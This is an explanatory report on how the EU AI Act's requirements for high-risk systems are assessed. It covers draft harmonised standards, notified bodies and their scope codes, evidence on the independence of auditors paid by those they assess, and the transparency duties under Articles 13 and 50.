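In July 2026 JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. Many of these have little to do with high-risk systems; one published standard sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists. The drafts below come closest to the Act's requirements. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

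| Draft | Subject | Part of the AI Act it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Article 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Article 15 |
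| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | Article 43 |

No standard on this list clearly covers robustness. An earlier edition of the sheet from Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 of prEN 18229, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. JTC 21 has since divided the old Part 1 into three, and none of its major projects on the newer sheet has robustness in its title. The international committee on AI, however, has published a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. For accuracy, the European list covers computer vision, while the international committee is drafting a standard for language systems, ISO/IEC 23282. CEN can adopt international standards as European ones where they fit the Act.

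JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how all these documents fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide contains no requirements and will not itself give a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its Enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, any other draft would have to enter its Enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be legally useful when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

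### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if two conditions are met. First, the request to the standards organisations must have failed: nobody accepted it, the standards missed their deadline, they depart from the request, or they do too little to address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely to appear within a reasonable period.

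CEN and CENELEC arguably met the first condition when they missed the August 2025 deadline. Whether the second is met is a matter of judgement, and the Commission has a reason to wait as long as JTC 21 seems close to finishing.

A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from one must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later references a standard on the same requirements, it has to repeal the specification, so a provider could face two sets of criteria within a couple of years. To write a specification, the Commission would also need technical expertise that it has so far mostly obtained from the standards committees. It might borrow the committees' unfinished drafts, which would save time but carry over their weaknesses.

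### How Buscemi and colleagues break a duty into checks

Providers and assessors can also derive criteria directly from the Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) does this for all the requirements on high-risk systems. The mapping is by researchers at public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden and has no legal force.

They began by sorting the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven are the principles of trustworthy AI from the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission before the Act existed. They added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divided each heading into sub-requirements and looked for established ways to check each one, first in standards, audit manuals and official guidance, then in the scientific literature where those were too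 vague.

The result is a list of methods, each classified by type of verification (control or test) and by target. A control examines how the provider has organised something, for instance whether it keeps a certain record or has built in a certain safeguard. A test measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. The target can be the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product, and a method may have more than one. For example, checking for drift, a change in the data that a system receives over time, concerns both data and processes.

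The classification shows where evidence is thin. Five of the seven methods for robustness and accuracy under Article 15 are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, while all seven methods for human oversight under Article 14 are controls. An assessor who followed the Article 14 methods would confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time, but would not measure how often operators notice that the system is wrong.

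Some of the methods also go beyond the law. Under human oversight, the mapping asks whether users can give or withhold consent and switch AI functions on or off. Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system and contains no such duty, so a failed check on consent would not by itself show that a provider had breached it. The difference probably comes from the ethics principles, in which "human agency" is broader than oversight. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that some sub-requirements are derived rather than explicit and that the law could be divided in other ways.

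A real high-risk system from the automotive industry illustrates the mapping. Carmakers would mostly meet requirements of this kind through vehicle legislation rather than Article 43, but they can still use the same checks, since a stress test works the same way whichever law requires it.

### One duty from article to test

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The mapping translates this into, among other things, a sub-requirement on "accuracy and uncertainty". The method for checking it is a test of the model's calibration, which examines whether the system's confidence scores match its performance.

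Suppose the emergency-department tool gives each patient a probability of needing intensive care within a day. The tool is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% do need intensive care. The provider runs it on the records of 1,000 past patients, with these invented results:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Patients who needed intensive care | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
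| 700 | 2% | 21 | 3% | 1 point |
| 200 | 10% | 30 | 15% | 5 points |
| 100 | 40% | 38 | 38% | 2 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of patients. In this example, the error is (700 × 1 + 200 × 5 + 100 × 2) / 1,000, or 1.9 percentage points. If the provider set a limit of 2 points before the test, the tool passes. If it instead limited the gap in each group to 3 points, the tool fails, because the middle group has a gap of 5 points, with 50% more patients needing intensive care than the tool predicted. Those may be the patients a busy nurse would send back to the waiting room.

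Neither Article 15 nor the mapping specifies the right limit. Buscemi and colleagues ask whether confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with performance, so their check keeps the law's vague word "appropriate". A harmonised standard could prescribe the measure and a minimum number of patients, but it could hardly set one limit for both emergency triage and exam scoring. The provider will therefore probably still make much of the decision, at least under internal control.

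A tool can be well calibrated without being accurate. In this sample, 89 of the 1,000 patients needed intensive care. A tool that gave all 1,000 a risk of 8.9% would be perfectly calibrated and useless for triage. The mapping lists no other method under "accuracy and uncertainty". It is not presented as exhaustive, but a provider that treated it as a complete checklist could pass with a tool that can't tell patients apart. An adequate test plan would also measure how well the tool separates patients who need intensive care from those who don't, and would repeat both measurements for groups such as the very old.

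### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Organisations that develop or use AI can be certified against it. To be certified, a company must set a policy and objectives for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems may affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and the reporting of concerns. The company selects the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

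This certificate, like an ISO 9001 certificate, covers the organisation, so it does not establish that any particular AI system meets Articles 9 to 15. An auditor could confirm that the company behind the emergency-department tool had a procedure for validating its models and had followed it, whichever of the two limits the company had chosen.

Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 does not amount to compliance with Article 17, although both concern procedures. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages AI to meet objectives it largely sets itself. A recruitment firm could aim to keep complaints from rejected applicants below 1%, achieve this and pass its audit. Article 17 requires procedures that ensure compliance with the Act, and a low complaint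 rate is weak evidence that a firm isn't discriminating when applicants never learn why they were rejected.

A company that already holds the certificate will probably have risk records, impact assessments and a list of who is responsible for what, and it can reuse much of this for Article 17. Buscemi and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for checking that a company has defined and documented its oversight of AI. But the company would still need to compare its procedures with Article 17 or EN 18286 and assess each high-risk system separately.

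### Who decides what counts as fair

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a panel of experienced recruiters judges 50 of the men and 30 of the women to be qualified. A ranking tool selects the same 80 people. If a standard on bias compares error rates, the tool passes, because it agrees with the panel about everyone. If the standard compares selection rates, the tool may well fail, because it selected 50% of the men but only 30% of the women. Which comparison is right depends partly on whether the panel's idea of "qualified" is itself fair, for instance whether it penalises career breaks. In a democracy, one would expect parliaments and courts to answer this question about discrimination, but an engineering committee could end up answering it when it writes the bias standard.

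In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, publicly objected that JTC 21 writes rules with legal effect while keeping its minutes and list of participants confidential. The group also found that corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts working on AI in France's national standards body, 50% in the United Kingdom's and 58% in the Netherlands' (Euronews, 2025). These figures don't measure how much influence those experts had on the standards, and companies do know the most about how the systems work. Still, attending meetings for years costs money, and large firms can afford it more easily than organisations of job applicants or asylum seekers.

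The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. The Commission also promised to reference only standards that properly address the risks. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers but don't draft anything. A JTC 21 presentation published by the Council of the EU states that public consultations are open to all interested parties and encourages authorities to join their national committees. According to CEN-CENELEC, ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

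The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025) and called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

During the inquiry, the European Ombudsman called the issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but did not rule on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission cited data protection and copyright as its reasons for withholding the minutes. Neither seems a strong reason to hide which organisations took part, and JTC 21 could presumably remove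 personal details from its minutes.

The Commission's promise to review each standard is a better answer if the review is thorough. The European Ombudsman asked which departments would carry it out, what criteria and expertise they would use, and whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with common specifications. EN 18286 offers little guidance, because a standard on procedures raises fewer questions about rights than the bias standard will. The rules on standard-setting may also change. The Commission has proposed replacing the general regulation under which CEN and CENELEC work, which Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

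More openness would not settle who should choose between error rates and selection rates. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged in the campaigners' report that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process rather than outcomes, and that a CE marking will not guarantee that a system is free of bias. A bias standard focused on process might only require the provider to pick a fairness measure and document the reasons. That would leave a question of rights to the company selling the tool, which has even less claim to decide it than the committee. If the standard fixed the measure, critics could at least read the choice and the Commission could reject it. The presumption of conformity also covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose tool fully met the standard.

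## Who assesses, who approves the assessors, and who pays them

When the law requires an outside assessor to apply the standards to a particular system, the assessor is usually a notified body, most often a private company that the provider has chosen and pays. Public authorities influence the result mainly by deciding who may become a notified body.

### From application to designation

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. According to *Notification*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an authority "notifies" a body by officially telling the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated that body.

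Member states can use authorities they already have. Germany planned to rely on those that notify assessors under existing product laws, unless lawmakers decided otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur does this for radio equipment, so it would also notify assessors for AI in radio equipment. The upper house of the German parliament cleared the national law implementing the AI Act in July 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, an association of inspection companies, welcomed the law and asked for efficient notification procedures soon. Other countries were late too. The deadline for naming both of the national authorities the Act requires was August 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that three of the 27 member states had done so by early that year.

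An assessor applies in the country where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims competence to assess. It normally encloses an accreditation certificate, in which the national accreditation body confirms that the assessor is competent and impartial for a given task. Each country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. Accreditation is not compulsory, but under Article 29 an applicant without a certificate must supply all the documents the notifying authority needs to verify and monitor its compliance with Article 31.

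Article 31 contains the actual tests. DATUREX's *Recital 126* reproduces the legislators' short version: independence, competence, no conflicts of interest, and suitable cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a notified body may hold a provider's training data and, in rare cases, its model. The main rules are:

- The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
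- Its managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
- It must always have enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. If it hires outside experts, it must be able to evaluate their work.
- It must have liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability.

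An inspection company can't assess a provider's system if the company's consultants helped write the technical documentation. But it could assess the same provider's products every year for a decade and come to depend on the fees, because Article 31 sets no limit on how much of a body's income may come from one customer.

If the applicant passes, the notifying authority informs the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it relied on other documents. If nobody objects, the body may start work. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission gives each body a single identification number, even if it works under several laws, and must keep a public list of the bodies and the activities each may carry out. If a body later fails to meet its requirements, the notifying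 authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate when it has reason to doubt a body's competence.

### What each accreditation standard qualifies a body to do

An accreditation certificate always refers to a particular standard. Jacobs and colleagues discuss four that matter for the AI Act. Here is what a body accredited under each could do with a face-recognition system that records employees' attendance:

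| Standard | Type of body | Possible work on the attendance system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Measure the error rate on a set of photographs and report it |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examine the system as installed at a factory gate and judge whether it meets the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier of management systems | Audit the provider's procedures for testing and releasing new versions |
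| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier of products, processes and services | Evaluate the system and its documentation, decide whether they meet the requirements, and issue a certificate |

A laboratory can report an error rate of 2% without deciding whether 2% is acceptable. An inspector can make that judgement but is not qualified to assess a quality management system. A body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is qualified to audit the management system but lacks the competence to assess the technology.

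European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of the national accreditation bodies, prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for assessment under Annex VII. Annex VII covers both the provider's procedures and the system's technical documentation, so EA considers it "more than just a QMS audit" and treats assessing the documentation as part of product certification. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that runs its own tests must also meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, and one that audits management systems must meet those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. The person who makes the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

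EA's preference is non-binding expert advice. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any member state had prescribed a standard for Annex VII.

For AI in products, EA mostly prefers ISO/IEC 17065 as well. The main exceptions concern Module H, a procedure based on auditing a manufacturer's whole quality system. There EA often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds parts of ISO/IEC 17020, so that auditors also know enough about the product to judge it. In three cases it prefers ISO/IEC 17020 alone. Jacobs and colleagues found that this is not a problem, even though inspectors can't assess quality systems. Two of the cases involve procedures that do not require an outside assessor, so AI in those products is not high-risk. The third is the final inspection of lifts, which manufacturers can only use together with Module H1, for which EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065.

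They conclude that the requirements for assessors suit the AI Act well, even where the assessment procedures do not. Their argument about the three exceptions holds up, although they work for an accreditation body and could be expected to favour accreditation. But it leaves open how much an assessor has to know about AI. The four standards are generic, and certifiers of organic bananas also use ISO/IEC 17065. The accreditor or the notifying authority has to check separately whether an applicant's staff can recognise a badly designed bias test, and it needs its own AI experts to do so.

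### The scope codes in Annex XIV

A body that knows a lot about X-ray images may know very little about voices. Notifying authorities therefore designate each body only for particular types of AI system. In 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV to the Act, with a list of codes for describing them. An applicant has to use these codes in its application, and they come in three groups:

- **AIP codes** refer to product laws. There is one for each of the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices.
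- **AIB codes** refer to biometric uses: remote identification (AIB 0201), categorisation (AIB 0202) and emotion recognition (AIB 0203).
- **AIH codes** refer to the underlying technology. Examples are systems that process signals and audio (AIH 0202), systems that process images and video (AIH 0204), and generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models (AIH 0301).

An authority can combine a code for the product or use with one or more codes for the technology. If the attendance system counts as remote identification and uses a conventional image classifier, its assessor would need AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. A body designated for AIB 0201 and AIH 0202 could assess a system that identifies people by their voices, but not this one. If the provider replaced the classifier with a general-purpose model that can also interpret pictures, the provider might need a body designated for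 AIH 0301.

The codes are still quite coarse. AIH 0204 covers both face recognition and tumour detection, so a lot depends on the code it is combined with. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps using other software, are harder to place. In April 2026, Nannini, Smith and colleagues pointed out in *AI Agents under EU Law* that the Act had no legal definition of an agent. Three months later, Annex XIV mentioned "Agentic AI" under AIH 0401, a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers, again without a definition. But Nannini and colleagues note that most agents use a large language model to decide which tools to call, and AIH 0301 covers systems based on such models. Until the Commission or the authorities settle this, a cautious applicant would ask for both codes.

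Annex XIV has no codes for recruitment, credit scoring or any of the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, because providers of those systems do not need a notified body. The Commission can add codes without new legislation. But if it moved recruitment software to outside assessment, it would have to add a code, and assessors would have to apply for it before they could assess any systems. That could easily take a year or two.

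### Bodies that already assess products

Many likely applicants are already notified bodies under a product law, and the Omnibus makes it easier for them to be designated under the AI Act as well. A body can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both laws, but only if the product law provides for it. The European Union gives the two medical device regulations as examples of laws that could do so. A body that works under several product laws applies only once, and its designation under the AI Act then covers AI under all of them. Authorities may also reuse documents from earlier designations.

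Existing bodies can also assess AI in products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked them, as part of their existing notification, against the paragraphs of Article 31 on independence, conflicts of interest, professional competence and staff. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

This deadline fits badly with the rest of the timetable, because the requirements for AI in these products apply only from 2 August 2028, about six months later. A recital describes the transitional power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it before any manufacturer is obliged to use it. Article 43(3) itself only sets a date for applying. On a more sensible reading, a body that applies in time can continue while the authority considers its application. This matters because a manufacturer who wants to launch a product in autumn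 2028 can't wait until August to find an assessor.

A second gap is that the transitional power covers the requirements for the system in Section 2, but Article 43(3) now also requires an assessment of the quality management system, which comes under Section 3. Legislators presumably meant existing bodies to assess both.

None of this helps with biometric systems, which no product law covers. They need newly designated bodies, and need them earlier, because the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. If the assessments take a year, as medical-device assessments in Spain often do, a provider that wants to launch on that date would have to start in December 2026.

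### How many bodies there are

In early 2026 there were still no notified bodies under the AI Act, according to Nannini and colleagues. In March, DEKRA (2026), a large German inspection company, described itself as the first accredited certification body for biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation only supports an application to become a notified body. DEKRA would still need a notifying authority to designate it and would then have to wait for the objection period to end.

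The number may have changed since then. The Commission's public list is the authoritative source for the current number, and a provider should check it for the body's codes as well as its name. A body that assesses AI in medical devices under the transitional power may not appear on the AI Act's list.

According to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Its members would benefit from quicker designation, so they have an interest in saying so. But the European Union later cited the slow development of national assessment arrangements as one of its reasons for postponing the rules, so the warning seems to have been correct.

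### Assessments for the AI Office

The third-party assessments for which the Commission's AI Office is responsible should mostly concern biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition system built on a general-purpose model that the same company trained. The AI Office is also responsible if another company in the same group trained the model.

Under Article 75(1e), the provider applies to the Commission instead of going directly to a notified body. The Commission must then entrust the work to a notified body, and can withdraw the work with immediate effect if that body does it badly.

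Article 75(1e) does not specify how the Commission picks the body. Since the Commission entrusts the work, the provider presumably cannot insist on a particular body. The Commission could pick at random, rotate among the bodies, or accept the provider's suggestion. This provision may be the only place in the Act where a company does not choose the private body that assesses it.

The AI Office also supervises these systems once they are on the market. If one causes harm, the Office's officials will have to investigate a system whose assessment they were responsible for, and they may be reluctant to find that the assessment was poor.

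### What an assessment costs

The AI Act sets no fees, but it requires those who set them to consider small providers' needs and reduce the fees in proportion to a provider's size. In its 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal, the Commission estimated that verification would cost between €3,000 and €7,500 per high-risk system. A supporting study it commissioned put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000.

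The first estimate, €7,500, looks low because it covers only 30 hours of work at an assumed rate of €250 an hour. In less than four working days, an assessor would have to read the technical documentation, examine the data, question the provider, perhaps run some tests, and write a reasoned report. An assessor probably couldn't do all this properly for a biometric system in that time, so either the real fees will be much higher or the assessments will be shallow.

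Testing also requires suitable data. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB expects notified bodies to need access to manufacturers' data sets and, where necessary, to independent, well-documented data sets for additional tests. Independent data would make an assessment much more informative, because a provider can't tune its system to photographs it has never seen. But collecting ten thousand photographs with proper consent is expensive, and a body that does it must recover the cost from its customers or lose money.

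How a body charges also affects how it behaves. With a fixed fee, every further question to the provider reduces its profit. With an hourly rate, it earns more when it finds problems, which encourages thoroughness but also gives it a reason to prolong the work. Instituto Pedro Nunes' *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med* describes a joint statement in which two groups of medical-device bodies asked for measures to keep their work economically sustainable. These could include reimbursement for extra work caused by incomplete documentation or repeated reviews. The groups were asking for more money, but reimbursement would also make it less costly for a body to send back a bad file.

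### Evidence from assessors paid by those they assess

The obvious objection is that a company which chooses and pays its assessor can switch to another if it doesn't like the result. The AI Act is too new to show whether this happens with AI, so the best evidence comes from assessments of factories, websites and breast implants.

The most convincing study is an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Normally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a different arrangement, which ran for two years:

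- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

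Because the plants were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by worse plants picking worse auditors. But the experiment can't establish which of the four changes accounted for most of the effect. Perhaps the fear of being caught by a repeat measurement would have been enough, even if plants had kept paying their auditors directly.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares the list of sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically signed up to websites and downloaded their programs to check for spam and spyware. About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites overall.

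Edelman's study of TRUSTe's seal was observational, and payment is only part of the explanation for the result. Dubious sites have more to gain from a seal, so they are more likely to apply, and a certifier with weak checks lets them in. Edelman also looked at a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which also depended on money from businesses. That seal had stricter conditions, and the sites that held it were slightly more trustworthy than average. So a certifier can take an applicant's money and still be reasonably careful. The US Federal Trade Commission later found more than 1,000 instances in which TRUSTe had not carried out the annual re-checks it advertised, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000.

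The breast implants are the case closest to the AI Act because they went through the same European system. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade described in its documents. Some 300,000 women received PIP implants, which were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997. According to *Schmitt*, a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying, and never had an implant tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

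The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The body had to act only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law governed whether patients could claim damages from the body, and courts in France and Germany spent years on the question.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient in order to keep a customer. The case is better evidence that an assessor who mainly checks documents, on dates the company knows, will miss a determined fraud. But the wish to keep customers can also weaken inspections, because surprise visits and laboratory tests cost money and annoy customers, and a body that insists on them may lose work to one that doesn't.

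### What carries over to AI

Annex VII creates the same incentive for biometrics that existed in Gujarat, but the auditors there were mostly small firms with little reputation to lose. Notified bodies in Europe are often large companies, and losing a designation would hurt them. A provider also can't apply to several bodies at once, and a body that refuses to approve a quality management system has to tell the others. Still, TÜV Rheinland was large and well known, so size and reputation are not enough.

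A second engineer can check a particulate reading like those in the Gujarat audits, but whether an AI system's data set is "sufficiently representative" is a matter of judgement. A body that wants to please its customer can therefore make a lenient decision that nobody could call false. In this respect, AI assessments are probably more vulnerable than the Gujarat audits. Precise standards would help, because numerical requirements leave less room for leniency.

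Some parts of an AI assessment are much easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, which vary from day to day. An authority with access to the attendance system can test it on new photographs in an afternoon. It can also compare a digital fingerprint of the software in use with that of the version the notified body examined. If the software runs on the customer's own computers, it would be easy to detect a provider that, like PIP, showed the assessor one product and sold another. This would be harder if the provider runs the software remotely.

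The shortage of assessors may protect their independence for now. If only one body is designated for face recognition, a provider can't threaten to go to a more lenient one. Providers could make that threat credibly if there were five or six bodies with spare capacity, so the pressure on assessors will probably grow as the shortage ends.

### Possible remedies

**Random assignment** removes the reward for leniency most directly. Gujarat's regulator adopted it for environmental audits in 2015. Under the AI Act it would generally require new legislation, because Article 43 lets providers choose any notified body. It would also achieve little with only two bodies to choose from. But the Commission could try it for the AI Office's cases once a few bodies have the right codes, and then compare their refusal rates with those of bodies that providers chose themselves.

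Under **central payment**, providers pay into a fund from which an authority pays the assessors. If providers still choose their assessors, however, the assessors still gain from being popular with them. Under Article 75(1e), the Commission entrusts the work to the assessor, but the provider pays directly. This seems less harmful than central payment with provider choice, provided that the Commission actually chooses the assessor and the fee does not depend on the result.

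**Limiting how notified bodies pay their assessors** is a more modest measure. The EU's 2008 general framework for product laws includes a rule that assessors' pay must not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or the results. Article 31 of the AI Act does not repeat this rule, but notifying authorities could still ask about bonuses when they examine an applicant's safeguards for impartiality.

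EU law now requires unannounced visits for many medical devices at least once every five years, a direct response to the PIP breast implant scandal. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced visits, whereas Module H of the 2008 framework expressly allows them. A notified body could write them into its contracts, but the first to do so would become less attractive to providers, so it would be better to require them of all notified bodies.

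Re-checks look like the best place to start. Market surveillance authorities can already examine systems on the market, and notifying authorities have to monitor the bodies they designate. Together they could draw a random sample of certified systems each year, repeat the measurable tests on data that neither the provider nor the notified body has seen, and publish how often the results differ. Providers could still choose their assessor, and re-checks would work even with very few notified bodies. They would not catch lenient judgements about vague requirements, and authorities would need money and skilled staff. But the sample could be small, because an auditor who doesn't know which readings will be checked has a reason to report all of them honestly. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fraction of the measurements.

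## Assessing transparency

Compliance with Article 13 of the AI Act is harder to re-check than a measurement, because the article concerns what a provider tells its customers and whether they can understand it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand and that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The Omnibus did not change the wording of these duties.

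For example, software that flags possible cheating in online exams by analysing recordings of candidates' screens is high-risk because Annex III lists the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests. A university that buys the software is the deployer, and its invigilators see the alarms. The invigilators need to know what an alarm means, when to distrust it, and what the software should not be used for.

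The software goes through internal control, so the assessor will normally be someone at the provider, but a hired auditor or an inspector from a market surveillance authority could do the same job. Any of them would check whether the information is complete and true, and whether its readers understand it.

### The separate duty in Article 50

Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer, whereas the transparency duties in Article 50 mostly benefit other people. The provider of a system that converses directly with people must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must learn this at the start of the first interaction, and the duty does not cover systems that work only in the background. Other parts of Article 50 cover the marking of AI-generated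 content, deepfakes and emotion recognition. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines on it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026).

A shop's chatbot therefore has to identify itself as an AI, but it needs instructions under Article 13 only if it is high-risk. The exam software needs the instructions, but this part of Article 50 does not apply to it because it doesn't converse with candidates. The university must still tell candidates that it uses the software, and if it penalises someone because of an alarm, that person can generally demand an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

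### Whether the information is complete

Article 13(3) contains twelve entries, which an assessor can use as a checklist. The instructions must give:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, with the metrics, and any known circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
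- where applicable, the system's technical means of explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret it (two entries);
- when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups, and details of the input data or of the data for training and testing (two entries);
- any changes that the provider had already planned at the first assessment;
- the human oversight measures;
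- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The assessor receives the instructions and the technical documentation, and should ask for the sales material too. Finding most of the entries takes an hour or two. The difficult ones are the six qualified by "where applicable", "when appropriate" or a similar phrase. If the instructions for the exam software contain nothing about particular groups, the assessor has to ask why. Candidates who use a screen magnifier produce unusual recordings, so it would be hard to justify leaving these candidates out of the instructions.

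The assessor also compares the instructions with the technical documentation. If the provider's risk file mentions false alarms on slow internet connections, the instructions should mention them too. For each entry, the assessor records which version of the document they read and where the information is, or why it is missing.

Article 13 does not specify how much detail is enough. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, sorts the required contents into three categories: the system's characteristics and performance, its risks and the circumstances that make it perform worse, and the means of interpreting its output. For the first, Schnurr recommends building on model cards, the short descriptions that many developers already publish with their models. A model card leaves out the rest of the system,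 so the provider would also have to explain how other software processes the model's output. In the exam software, a rule that suppresses alarms shorter than three seconds could matter as much as the model.

Schnurr does not think providers should hand over the whole technical documentation. A selection is easier to read and protects trade secrets, as long as deployers can still draw useful conclusions from it. The Commission may offer more precise advice. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in May, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, that its 2026 draft guidelines covered only classification and that guidance on compliance would follow.

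### A taxonomy and a graded scale

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is one of two published standards that can make this check more systematic. It lists information that somebody might disclose about an AI system at four levels: context, system, model and datasets. The system level includes functional limitations, precluded uses and comparisons with alternative systems, and the dataset level includes the data's origin and biases.

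The levels in ISO/IEC 12792 are layers of a system, not grades, so a system cannot score "level 3". CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 12792 as a European standard in November 2025, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 13. The standard intended to provide that presumption is still a draft.

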